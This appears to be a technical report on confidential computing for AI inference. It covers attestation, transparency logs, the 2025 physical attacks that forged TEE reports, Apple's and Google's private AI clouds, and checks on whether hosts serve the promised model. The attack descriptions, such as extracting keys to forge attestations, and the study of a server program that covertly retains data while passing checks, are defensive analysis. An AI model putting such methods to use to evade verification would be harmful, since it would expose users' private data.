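Strict checks can also reject an honest server because of a buggy sensor or a late firmware update. The app then has to refuse to send the question, and the customer gets no answer. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about large AI clusters, where a false alarm can get hardware worth millions rejected and idle the machines that depend on it. There will be pressure to add an exception that lets the traffic through, but an exception the host can trigger would undo the guarantee.

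### Joining the reports of CPU and GPU

The server described so far has only a main processor (CPU), but large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), which have their own memory and usually come from a different maker. The weights and the customer's question have to pass from the CPU to the GPU, and a proof about the CPU doesn't cover the GPU.

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs therefore have a confidential mode with its own measurements, keys and certificates. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesters a composite device. Their example is a large network router with a computer in each slot. Only the main slot, which they call the lead attester, can communicate with the verifier, so it collects the others' evidence and sends it with its own description of how the router is put together. In an AI server, the confidential virtual machine on the CPU is the lead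 attester.

The private AI company Tinfoil builds its servers this way, as Gloria Z describes. The first program to run in the virtual machine reads a configuration file that the CPU's measurement covers. It then fetches the GPUs' attestations and adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs, so a customer can check the whole machine in one step.

The lead attester can pass on the GPU's signed evidence, which lets the pharmacy's verifier confirm NVIDIA's signature directly. Or it can check the evidence itself and report only that it passed. The verifier then also has to trust the checking program, though the CPU's report includes that program's hash and someone can inspect the program.

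The connection between the CPU and GPU also needs protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several designs. In the one that is simplest to reason about, only the GPU can decrypt the data, and the CPU passes along encrypted messages it can't read. More commonly, both chips have a TEE, and the CPU decrypts the question, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again for the GPU. A third design attaches an ordinary GPU to the CPU's TEE, for accelerators with no confidential mode. New accelerators support a standard protocol, SPDM, for setting up an encrypted link that ends inside the confidential virtual machine, so the host's operating system sees only encrypted data. The largest models need many GPUs, and the links between those GPUs need protection too, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover.

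However the designers arrange this, two companies each sign a statement. NVIDIA's signature shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but the software on the CPU has to establish that this GPU is the one it is connected to. In the terms used for vendor contracts, the GPU's guarantee depends on an assumption that only the CPU side can discharge.

### What a matching measurement is worth

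Suppose all of this works and the pharmacy's app receives a measurement, a string of 96 hexadecimal digits, that matches the reference value. If the host supplied both, the pharmacy has learned only that the host is running the software it claims to run. That software could still copy every conversation, and its hash would match. Trusted Computing Group concludes that a hash becomes meaningful only when it's tied to something real, such as an audit.

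Publishing the deployed program lets outsiders examine it, hash the file themselves, and confirm that servers report the same value. But a compiled program is very hard to read, so they also want the source code and evidence that it produced this program. A reproducible build provides that evidence. The developer fixes every input, including the compiler and libraries, so that anyone who builds the source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Many builds aren't reproducible because their output includes details of the machine that ran them. A weaker substitute is to have an independent service, such as GitHub's, do the build and sign a record of which source it used.

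The large hosts have each done part of this, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on TEEs. Google publishes and signs the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so customers can check that a server runs the firmware Google intended. But it doesn't publish the source, and outsiders can't repeat the build. Microsoft has published the source of the layer it inserts beneath its customers' virtual machines, but outsiders can't verify that a running copy was built from that source.

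Even if the public software is good, the host could run the inspected version for almost everyone and a special build for one customer, with the special build's hash on the list of approved values. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It's a public record that the operator can add to, but can't delete from or alter without detection. The app accepts a server only if its measurement is in the log, so the special build has to be logged publicly before it can receive any questions.

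The app can check this without downloading the log. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, as Sun and Evans do with components, and signs the final hash, called the root. To show that an entry is in the tree, the operator supplies one hash for each level. The app combines the entry's hash with these in turn and compares the result with the signed root. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes. A dishonest operator could still keep a second log for its target, which outsiders can catch only by comparing the roots that different customers receive.

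A log leaves evidence of a bad build, but a malicious version can go unnoticed if nobody reads the entries. Reading everything is impossible, so Trusted Computing Group suggests one vetted audit whose cost all the customers share. This also suits vendors who want to keep their code private. NVIDIA expects the parties to a confidential AI service to agree on signed files, measured builds, network paths and logging rules without reading each other's source code. It reserves source review or outside audits for deployments that need more assurance. The pharmacy probably needs that extra assurance, because it promises customers that vendors can't read about their medicines.

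An audit applies to one hash, though. If the host patches a security hole after the audit, the auditor's report covers only the earlier version. The pharmacy can delay the patch until the auditor has reviewed it, running software with a known hole in the meantime, or accept the patch and rely on the log alone for a while. Accepting an urgent fix is usually better, as long as the log keeps the patched version available for later review.

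### What the proof leaves out

If every check passes, the pharmacy knows that a genuine chip with a known firmware version signed the report after the nonce arrived. It also knows that the chip recorded this software at startup and that the app is encrypting to a key the software holds. This is much stronger evidence than a host's assurance, but it doesn't prove everything the pharmacy promised its customers.

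NVIDIA is frank about where the protection ends. It lists the following exclusions, to which the table adds what each could mean for the medication assistant:

| NVIDIA's exclusion | What could happen | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious software image from the model provider | The image sends conversations to the developer, and its hash still matches | Outside inspection of the image |
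| Vulnerable inference code | A crafted request makes the engine reveal another customer's messages | Testing, and fast patches |
| Logging by the application | The pharmacy's own scaffold saves the questions | Inspection of the scaffold and its settings |
| A compromised administrator of attestation or key release | The administrator approves a bad measurement | A public log, and a second person's approval |
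| Side channels | The host infers something from timing or memory use | Chip updates, and messages padded to equal length |
| Physical attack | Someone with access to the server extracts a key | Guarded buildings and control over the hardware |
| Denial of service | The host switches the server off | A second host |

The first three have nothing to do with the chip. A TEE keeps outsiders away from a program, but it doesn't stop the program from giving data away. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI agent inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud and verifies that it's exactly the software they chose. The agent gets its answers from Claude, so by design it sends every prompt out of the TEE to Anthropic. The pharmacy would be in the same position if it put its scaffold in a TEE and then called a model outside one.

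Side channels are leaks through a computer's observable behavior, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Researchers have repeatedly used them to recover secrets from Intel and AMD chips, and the makers have fixed many of these leaks with updates. The verifier therefore has to check the firmware version, and it may need to reject a chip today that it accepted last month. Even with every update installed, the host can see when a message arrives and roughly how long it is, and with enough other information it may be able to guess who sent it.

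Attestation supports the privacy promise if someone has inspected the code. For example, it can show that the server runs a program written to delete each conversation within the hour. It can't show that deletion works in every case, and it doesn't cover the customer's phone, which would need its own attestation.

For the dosing promise, a report can confirm only that the server loaded the weights and prompt the pharmacy tested, not that the model's advice is sound. (A TEE can also sign a record of the tests themselves.)

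### The physical attacks of 2025

Software can partly remedy most of NVIDIA's exclusions, but not physical attack. Until 2025, many users of TEEs treated such attacks as practical only in a laboratory. An earlier estimate put the necessary equipment at about $170,000.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that cost far less. WireTap, published on September 30, used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract a signing key from a server with Intel's older SGX technology. With the key, the researchers could forge reports that Intel's own checking software accepted. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private. The network's key release worked as designed, but the forged report led it to release a secret meant only for genuine TEEs. Battering RAM, published at around the same time by researchers in Belgium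 and Britain, also defeated protections on Intel and AMD servers, with a device that cost about $50.

Four weeks later, in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap's result to current hardware, again for under $1,000 and with secondhand parts a hobbyist can buy. They took an attestation key from a fully patched Intel server with Intel's highest trust rating. One of their forged TDX reports passed verification even though it contained nonsense in place of the measurements. On AMD's latest server chips, they extracted a secret key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

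Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, without breaking an NVIDIA chip. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. The software on the CPU should have guaranteed that the GPU was the one attached to it, but they could now forge whatever the CPU reported. They ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's check. If this happened to the pharmacy, a customer's app would show valid reports from Intel and NVIDIA while the conversation ran on an ordinary server, where it could be read.

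All three attacks require physical access to a machine, so they can't be carried out by remote hackers or by administrators at a keyboard, the people TEEs mainly exist to keep out. But the attacker doesn't need access to the pharmacy's own server. An attacker can use a key from any trusted chip of the right kind to sign reports about any machine, so they could buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to impersonate a protected server. They would still have to get the customer's traffic sent to them. The host's own staff are the obvious worry, because the host controls the routing.

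Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind lie outside their threat model, the list of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. AMD planned no firmware updates, and Intel indicated that an update couldn't change the memory encryption in its current chips. Their reply is consistent with their documents, which had said before the attacks that their server TEEs don't fully protect against someone with physical access. But many customers had bought the TEEs to avoid trusting the machine's operator, who always has physical access.

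The pharmacy promised that once a message leaves the phone, no vendor's staff, including the host's, can obtain its text. On today's hardware, it can promise only that the host's staff can't obtain the text without physically tampering with a server. The chipmaker's guarantee assumes that nobody tampers with the server, and only the host can make sure of that.

### Proving where the chip is

A normal attestation doesn't show who has physical custody of the chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* claims that a person can run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's data center. Several projects now try to add a statement that a particular chip is in a particular company's custody.

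The simplest option is for the host to sign one. Microsoft's Azure already does this, through a certificate that leads back to Microsoft. Amazon's Nitro system does too, in a single document signed by AWS. But Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's chips do, so AWS is the root of trust for everything. Google had no such signature for its Intel and AMD virtual machines when the post appeared, though it was reportedly working on one.

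Intel has designed the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a common format that any operator could use to declare that it controls a machine. The operator signs the identifier for the processor's platform, which every TDX report already contains. Resetting the machine to its factory state gives it a new identifier, and the old endorsement no longer applies, so operators can recover after a suspected theft of keys. Intel had published the specification but not the tools to use it, and AMD had announced nothing comparable.

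For operators that can't or won't sign, a project called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that specific hardware is in a specific provider's possession. It plans to add cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but only the visits were in operation, and visiting chips one at a time doesn't scale to a large cloud. The pharmacy could also have its app accept only an allowlist of individual processors that it knows are in secure buildings, which Chuang and colleagues mention as the stricter option. The app would then reject a key taken from a secondhand server, but not one that an employee took from a listed machine.

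One reader of the post asked whether the advice was just to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. To some extent it is, but the trust is narrower than before. Without a TEE, the pharmacy relies on every administrator with the right password not to look, while with a TEE and a custody statement, it relies on the host to keep people from tampering with its machines, in buildings that have guards, cameras and biometric locks. To tamper with a machine, someone has to bring equipment, reach the right server and leave without a trace. This probably deters an ordinary employee, but it would do less against a government that can order the host to cooperate, since the host also controls the network around the server and some of the firmware.

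### Signature keys fixed in silicon

Every step of attestation assumes that nobody can work out a private key mathematically. An attacker who could do that would not need physical access to the chip, as they would to steal the key from it.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing its own unreleased models. The companies said the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which cover algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also didn't mention signatures or attestation, so the announcement doesn't establish whether anyone can forge an attestation.

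How quickly a signature algorithm can be replaced is a practical question. A website can change its certificate in an afternoon, but a chip's oldest code is part of the silicon. When a server powers on, that code checks the signature on the first firmware, using an algorithm and a key that the maker chose at design time. No later update can change that algorithm. New firmware can add modern signatures further up the chain, but the chip still checks an old-style signature before running that firmware. Someone who could forge the old-style signature could load their own firmware, which can misreport everything above it.

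*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, in guidance issued on December 2, warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's life, and that buying the wrong equipment now could mean expensive replacement later. The agency wants buyers to give these parts priority. In conference slides that March, Stern (2026) had advised that all new hardware should at least be upgradable to full quantum resistance, which likely requires a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust.

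The US government's deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant encryption don't bind the pharmacy's host. From January 1, 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and federal agencies have until 2030 to finish the change. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Intel, AMD and NVIDIA didn't sign it. They may well have their own plans, but the pharmacy should ask for those plans in writing because it depends on their keys.

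Putting a newer algorithm into the silicon is not enough either. Shortly before the December announcements, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The company found no practical break but said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported. Still, a chip designed today may outlive confidence in whichever algorithm its maker picks, so a root of trust that supports more than one algorithm would remain trustworthy for longer.

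Encryption has a related problem that needs fixing sooner. A forged attestation can mislead only an app that accepts it after it is forged, but anyone who records encrypted traffic today can keep it until someone finds a way to read it. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. The pharmacy's privacy promise therefore has to hold for as long as anyone could still have a copy. The app can and should use post-quantum encryption for new conversations well before the host replaces its chips, because no later change will protect conversations that have already been recorded.

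The pharmacy can depend less on any one chip maker by requiring evidence from two independent roots of trust, as Apple does for the part of Private Cloud Compute that runs on Google's servers.

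## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that includes the assistant Siri, handles simple requests on the customer's device and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). When Apple introduced PCC in 2024, it controlled nearly every layer. It made the device, the operating system, the server's chips, the server's software and the model, and it ran the data centers. In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's servers, which use Intel and NVIDIA processors, and told customers that the same promise applied.

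### The five requirements of 2024

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers need readable text to run a model on it. PCC therefore can't use the encryption a messaging app uses, which lets only the recipient's phone read a message. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* instead sets five requirements for servers that process readable data.

Stateless computation means the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards, even in logs. The program that runs the model deletes each request's data after replying. A security processor called the Secure Enclave also generates a new random key for the server's disk at every restart without saving the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

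Apple also wanted enforceable guarantees, which hold because of how the system works and not because staff follow a policy. The device encrypts each request directly to the keys of servers it has already checked. The guarantees don't depend on the load balancers that route the request, because the load balancers don't have those keys.

The rule against privileged runtime access applies to Apple's own administrators. The servers have no remote shell, no debugger and no general-purpose log, and only preselected measurements can leave them. Engineers have to resolve outages without these tools.

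Non-targetability means that an attacker who controls one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and the routing information doesn't identify the customer. The device also encrypts each request so that only some of the servers can decrypt it. In a hypothetical example where 50 out of 10,000 servers can decrypt each request, an attacker who controls one could decrypt about 0.5% of requests and couldn't choose whose.

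Apple still has to turn away devices that aren't entitled to use PCC, without learning which device is asking, so it uses blind signatures. Suppose Apple's public key is (N, e) and its secret key is d. The device turns a token into a number m, picks a random number r, and sends Apple m·r^e mod N. Apple confirms that the device is eligible and raises the number to the power d, which gives m^d·r mod N. The device divides out r to get m^d, a valid signature on a token Apple has never seen. When the token later arrives with a request, Apple can verify its signature but can't tell which device it signed the token for.

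Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone to see whether it follows this protocol. It does, with some lapses on the server side. The servers accepted one-time tokens between two and five times. They also skipped two checks that Apple had described in its documentation or published code, including a signature check on a longer-lived credential. These lapses mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. Another flaw affects privacy, because a value stored with each token could link requests from the same device, though only the server that processes the request receives everything needed to make the link.

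The last requirement, verifiable transparency, lets outsiders test the other four. Apple lists the measurement of every production build in a transparency log, and devices refuse servers whose measurement isn't listed. Researchers can download the software, run it on a Mac in a simulated server, and collect bounties of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek. However, Apple has up to 90 days after logging a build to publish it, so devices could rely on that build for three months before outsiders can examine it. And because the builds aren't reproducible, as Dittmar and colleagues note, outsiders can't confirm that the source code Apple has released is the code it compiled.

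Outsiders need to examine the software because a program that mishandles data can pass every automatic check. For *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small imitation of a PCC service that processes photographs. They wrote two server programs and put both in the approved log. On 27 photographs, both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical files, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data per picture, enough to reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly. Husain and Nguyen don't allege that Apple does this, and their imitation doesn't reproduce the real PCC, which restricts what a server can store or send. But the experiment shows why someone needs to read a program before it goes in the log.

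Apple's threat model includes attackers with physical access, which Intel and AMD exclude from theirs. Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it and arming its tamper switch. Staff check the server again at the data center while an outside observer watches, and Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after that check. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that sets up PCC servers.

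### What Apple added for Google Cloud

Apple built its newest models with Google, using technology behind Google's Gemini models. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use, can now run on Google Cloud. Intel's processors provide the confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs run the model in confidential mode. Google's Titan security chip protects the server's startup. Apple also continues to run Private Cloud Compute on its own chips.

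InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes a commentator who calls the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". That seems fair, and it makes the case useful to other integrators, because few of them choose suppliers for privacy alone.

Apple's promise now depends on conditions that only other companies can ensure, such as nobody tampering with the servers in Google's buildings. Apple added several measures to deal with this.

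Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. It's meant to stop supply-chain attacks, in which someone alters or swaps a server before it goes into service. It should also help against attacks like those of 2025, because a server bought secondhand for its key wouldn't be in the ledger. Nobody, including Google, could list a rogue machine briefly and then delete its entry unnoticed. The ledger wouldn't reveal tampering with a properly listed machine. Apple's announcement doesn't mention component imaging or an outside observer for Google's servers.

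A confidential virtual machine normally treats the host's software as hostile and leaves it unchecked. A hostile host can still extract information through side channels, so Apple applies its transparency and no-access rules to that software too, from the firmware up. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose. This gives researchers more code to inspect, but that code would otherwise have been hidden from them.

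Apple keeps the decryption keys in a confidential virtual machine that is separate from the inference engine and receives no outside input. An attacker might send a request crafted to exploit a bug in the engine. If the engine's machine also held the keys, the attacker could take them and read other customers' requests. A dedicated process reads each request first, and Apple limits how long an attacker can keep access by recycling the shared inference software after a short time.

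Apple devices accept only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google can't substitute its own version even though it runs the machines. Apple itself could still approve something harmful. To let outsiders catch that, Apple promised to publish all the compiled software and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

### The arithmetic of two roots

Apple requires software attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak customers' data if compromised. InfoQ takes this to mean that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone wouldn't be enough.

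Suppose each root has a 1% chance of compromise in some period, and the two are independent. The chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times better than relying on one root. Now suppose that a single cause defeats both roots with probability c, and that otherwise each fails separately with probability q. Then

P(a given root fails) = c + (1 − c)q

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)q²

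If each root's total risk stays at 1%, the benefit of the second root depends on how much of that risk is shared:

| Share of each root's risk that comes from a common cause | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

The risk that both roots are compromised doubles if just one compromise in a hundred has a common cause. If all the risk is shared, the second root adds no protection.

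Several common causes could compromise both chips. They are in the same building, so one person with the right equipment may be able to reach both. The two vendors may also use the same signature algorithm, and a mathematical break in it would defeat both chips at once. Google both makes Titan and runs the servers, so if Google were the attacker, or a government compelled it to act as one, Titan's chance of compromise would be close to 100%. The customer would then depend on the other root, and if that is Intel's, Google has physical access to the chip.

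The multiplication also applies only when both roots attest to the same component. If Intel alone attested to the software on the CPU and NVIDIA alone to the GPU, an attacker who defeated either one might get the data. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, which is higher than the chance that a single root fails. In the 2025 attack on NVIDIA's attestation, a genuine GPU report gave no protection once the researchers could forge the CPU's. Apple's rule avoids this problem by requiring two roots per component, but the announcement doesn't name the pair for each component.

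Perhaps the most likely common cause is a bug in Apple's own software, since any number of roots would correctly confirm that the server is running the approved version, even if that version contains the bug. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw of this kind in PCC's software for Apple's own servers. An outside researcher found it using Apple's simulated server, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. A second root would not have caught the flaw, but publishing the software allowed the researcher to find it.

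### What was in force by December 2026

Apple said in June that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, but it didn't specify which protections were still missing. It doesn't appear to have announced since then that the set is complete.

Apple also promised to update its PCC Security Guide later in the year. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks revisions to companies' documents, recorded a reorganized version on July 7. The contents page it captured that summer lists chapters on new features, but no chapter title mentions Google Cloud, Intel or NVIDIA. The chapters may cover the extension, but this doesn't look like the promised account of it. Husain and Nguyen, writing in November, still cite only Apple's June announcement for the Google version. They note that this version adds independent roots of trust but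 also more vendors, firmware and supply chains that customers have to trust.

One of the new chapters describes an agent that holds a conversation over several turns with "bounded cross-request state", so some information now outlasts a single request. That may be reasonable for a conversation, but it's a looser rule than the original promise to delete everything after each reply.

The published outside tests don't show whether the Google version works as described. Dittmar and colleagues finished their tests in March 2026, before the extension, and Sentry's flaw concerned Apple's own servers. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer on Apple's forum asked what evidence customers would get about where a request was processed, and whether businesses could keep their data in a particular region. InfoQ reported in July that the Google Cloud regions were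 undisclosed, and quoted the same commentator asking what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that Apple would not. Apple's design should make an order to hand over stored conversations useless, because there are none, but an order to tamper with a running server would be a harder test of that design.

NVIDIA writes of its technology that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at people's data. That claim is too strong, because NVIDIA's own list of exclusions includes physical attacks and logging by the application. By December 2026, customers had Apple's detailed description of the Google servers, but considerably less outside evidence about them than about Apple's own servers.

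### Google's Private AI Compute

Google owns almost every part of its similar service, Private AI Compute. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how phones send private requests to Gemini models running on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. AMD supplies the protected processors for the front-end servers, and Cloudflare and Fastly run the relays that hide customers' network addresses.

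| | PCC on Apple's chips | PCC on Google Cloud | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the servers | Apple | Google | Google |
| Makes the chips that process the data | Apple | Intel and NVIDIA | Google and AMD |
| Approves the software | Apple | Apple | Google |
| Open to outside inspection | Compiled software and some source code | Compiled software, as promised in June 2026 | Hashes of the software at launch; more for auditors Google admits |

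The phone encrypts its request to a key held by Keystore, an internal Google service. Keystore decrypts only for a server that has an authorization token. Another internal service, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the server properly.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of the system that the security firm NCC Group carried out at Google's request. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, including 15 on the public summary. They examined the architecture, the encrypted connections, the front-end server, the relay and the transparency log. The AMD-based platform and the phone apps were out of scope, so the review doesn't cover the whole path from the customer's screen to the model.

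The reviewers reported 11 findings: three medium-risk, four low-risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker overload a service. The third was that Google might identify a customer by matching the time of a login with the time of a request, especially when few people are using the system. Google replied that heavy traffic hides individuals. The reviewers also noted that Google and a relay company could identify customers by working together, which their contract forbids.

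The reviewers didn't have the access to test whether a crash would save memory in readable form, so Google's staff crashed the programs and showed them the result over a shared screen. Auditors needed internal access to verify the software because Google had published hashes of its programs but not the programs themselves. Google planned to open more to inspection later.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the data is well protected from a rogue employee and from outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. They consider that power unavoidable because whoever designs a chip can build a leak into it, and methods that compute on encrypted data are still many orders of magnitude too inefficient to run a modern model. This argument is good for the chip but weaker for Borg Prime, which could authorize a doctored server on Google's orders. Google could make this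 much harder to hide by publishing the software and letting phones check the evidence themselves, as Apple does.

Google's 2025 design discards a customer's data when the session ends, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports plans for a memory on the server that works across devices. Such a system can still be private, but Google will need to make a different promise about what data it keeps and support that promise with evidence.

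### A version for everyone else

A pharmacy can't buy Apple's servers or Google's TPUs. *OpenPcc (2026)* proposes an open system that runs on hardware anyone can rent, and compares it with the large companies' designs on seven properties: end-to-end encryption, data deletion, reproducible builds, anonymity, attestation, separation of trust, and non-proprietary hardware. Separation of trust means that the company running the service isn't also the one vouching for it. Apple lacks this property in the comparison, which covers only PCC on Apple's own chips. The Google Cloud version would do better, since Intel and NVIDIA vouch for machines that Apple doesn't own. The paper's table lists Google's service as having separation of trust, but its text criticizes Google for lacking it. NCC Group's description of Borg Prime supports the criticism in the text.

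OpenPcc's developers measured how much the protection slows Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the median delay before the first word grew by 6.73%, and the median speed after that fell by 3.78%. In the worst case, a short prompt processed on its own, the delay grew by 28.9%. A full attestation took about two seconds, but if a hundred requests share one, it adds an average of about 22 milliseconds to each. These slowdowns are modest, though the test didn't include a model spread over many GPUs.

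In the prototype, Intel's checking service examines the evidence from both the CPU and the GPU and signs a single result, and the client verifies only Intel's signature. Anyone who could forge that signature would defeat both checks, so the prototype doesn't have two independent roots of trust in Apple's sense. The client also accepts processors whose firmware Intel reports as out of date. The security analysis assumes an attacker can't obtain the chips' keys, although Chuang and colleagues had extracted one from an Intel server the year before. A pharmacy that adopted the system should tighten the firmware rule and add a list of permitted machines.

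### What Siri says

Apple's promises about PCC cover how it handles a request and which software processes it, not whether Siri's answers are sound. Even if every part of PCC worked as intended, Siri could give a customer dangerous advice about ibuprofen, and the deletion of the conversation would make the mistake harder to investigate.

Dittmar and colleagues gave PCC's model thousands of exam questions between December 2025 and March 2026. That was before the move to Google Cloud, so newer models may do better. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the model sometimes gave several answers to questions with only one correct answer, most noticeably in biology and health.

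## Checking that the host serves the promised model

Apple publishes the software its servers run, and its devices connect only to servers running that software. But a pharmacy that rents a model from an ordinary host usually gets only a model name and the output text. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that the name is a claim, not an attestation. Model substitution means serving a different or degraded model under the promised name. It can be fraud or an accident, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

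### How hosts of the same model come to differ

The problem is easiest to see with open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to run, so many hosts sell the same model under the same name. One of these developers, Moonshot AI, began to hear of odd benchmark scores after it released Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of these scores to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for the model's thinking mode on its own service, but it can't enforce them on other hosts' servers. (With top-p sampling, the engine keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest.)

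Chat templates cause subtler problems. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation's list of messages into the single string a model reads, adding markers to show who is speaking. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine and sent it Moonshot's 4,000 test requests. Many of these should lead to a tool call, a structured message in which the model asks the surrounding software to do something, such as look up a drug label. The engineer's copy produced 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own servers.

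The main cause was that vLLM had silently dropped an option that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The template also inserted stray program code wherever an earlier message was empty, and vLLM discarded calls whose identifier lacked an expected prefix. After Moonshot corrected the template, the engineer counted 1,007 valid calls. Nobody had changed the weights, so their hash would have been the same before and after the fix.

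Hosts also choose different precisions, and lower precision can affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's offer of one model) for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Only 4 advertised 16-bit weights, while 15 advertised 8-bit, 8 advertised 4-bit and 10 didn't state a precision. A pharmacy whose contracts assume 16-bit weights would have to rule out most of these endpoints.

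A host can also commit fraud by answering some requests with a cheaper model and billing for the expensive one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers of model access. About 45.8% of the endpoints studied failed an identity check, and one sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These resellers are the disreputable part of the market, so the figure is weak evidence about large cloud companies.

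### Moonshot's tests of its hosts

Moonshot AI responded to the complaints by testing hosts and publishing the results. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service on two measures.

The F1 score measures whether the model calls a tool at the right times, taking Moonshot's service as correct. If TP is the number of requests on which both call a tool, then

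F1 = 2 × TP / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

The repaired vLLM copy made 1,325 calls and Moonshot's service made 1,274. The published scores imply that about 1,086 of these coincided, which gives a score of 2 × 1,086 / 2,599, or 83.57%. That is about as high as anyone can expect, because the model samples at random and even Moonshot's own service averages only 84% against itself. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 80%.

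The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of a host's calls that fit the required format. In the row for the host Together, for example, 911 of 1,266 calls were valid, and 911 / 1,266 = 71.96%. The remaining 355 might have lacked a field, added one or nested it in the wrong place. These are the results for Kimi K2 0905 on November 15, 2025:

| Service | Calls made | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | F1 |
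|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,398 | 1,398 | 100% | at least 80% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Infinigence | 1,257 | 1,257 | 100% | at least 80% |
| NovitaAI | 1,299 | 1,299 | 100% | at least 80% |
| SiliconFlow | 1,305 | 1,302 | 99.77% | at least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.70% | at least 80% |
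| vLLM (the engine itself) | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% | at least 80% |
| SGLang (the engine itself) | 1,269 | 928 | 73.13% | at least 80% |
| Volc | 1,330 | 969 | 72.86% | at least 80% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 901 | 72.49% | at least 80% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,277 | 925 | 72.44% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

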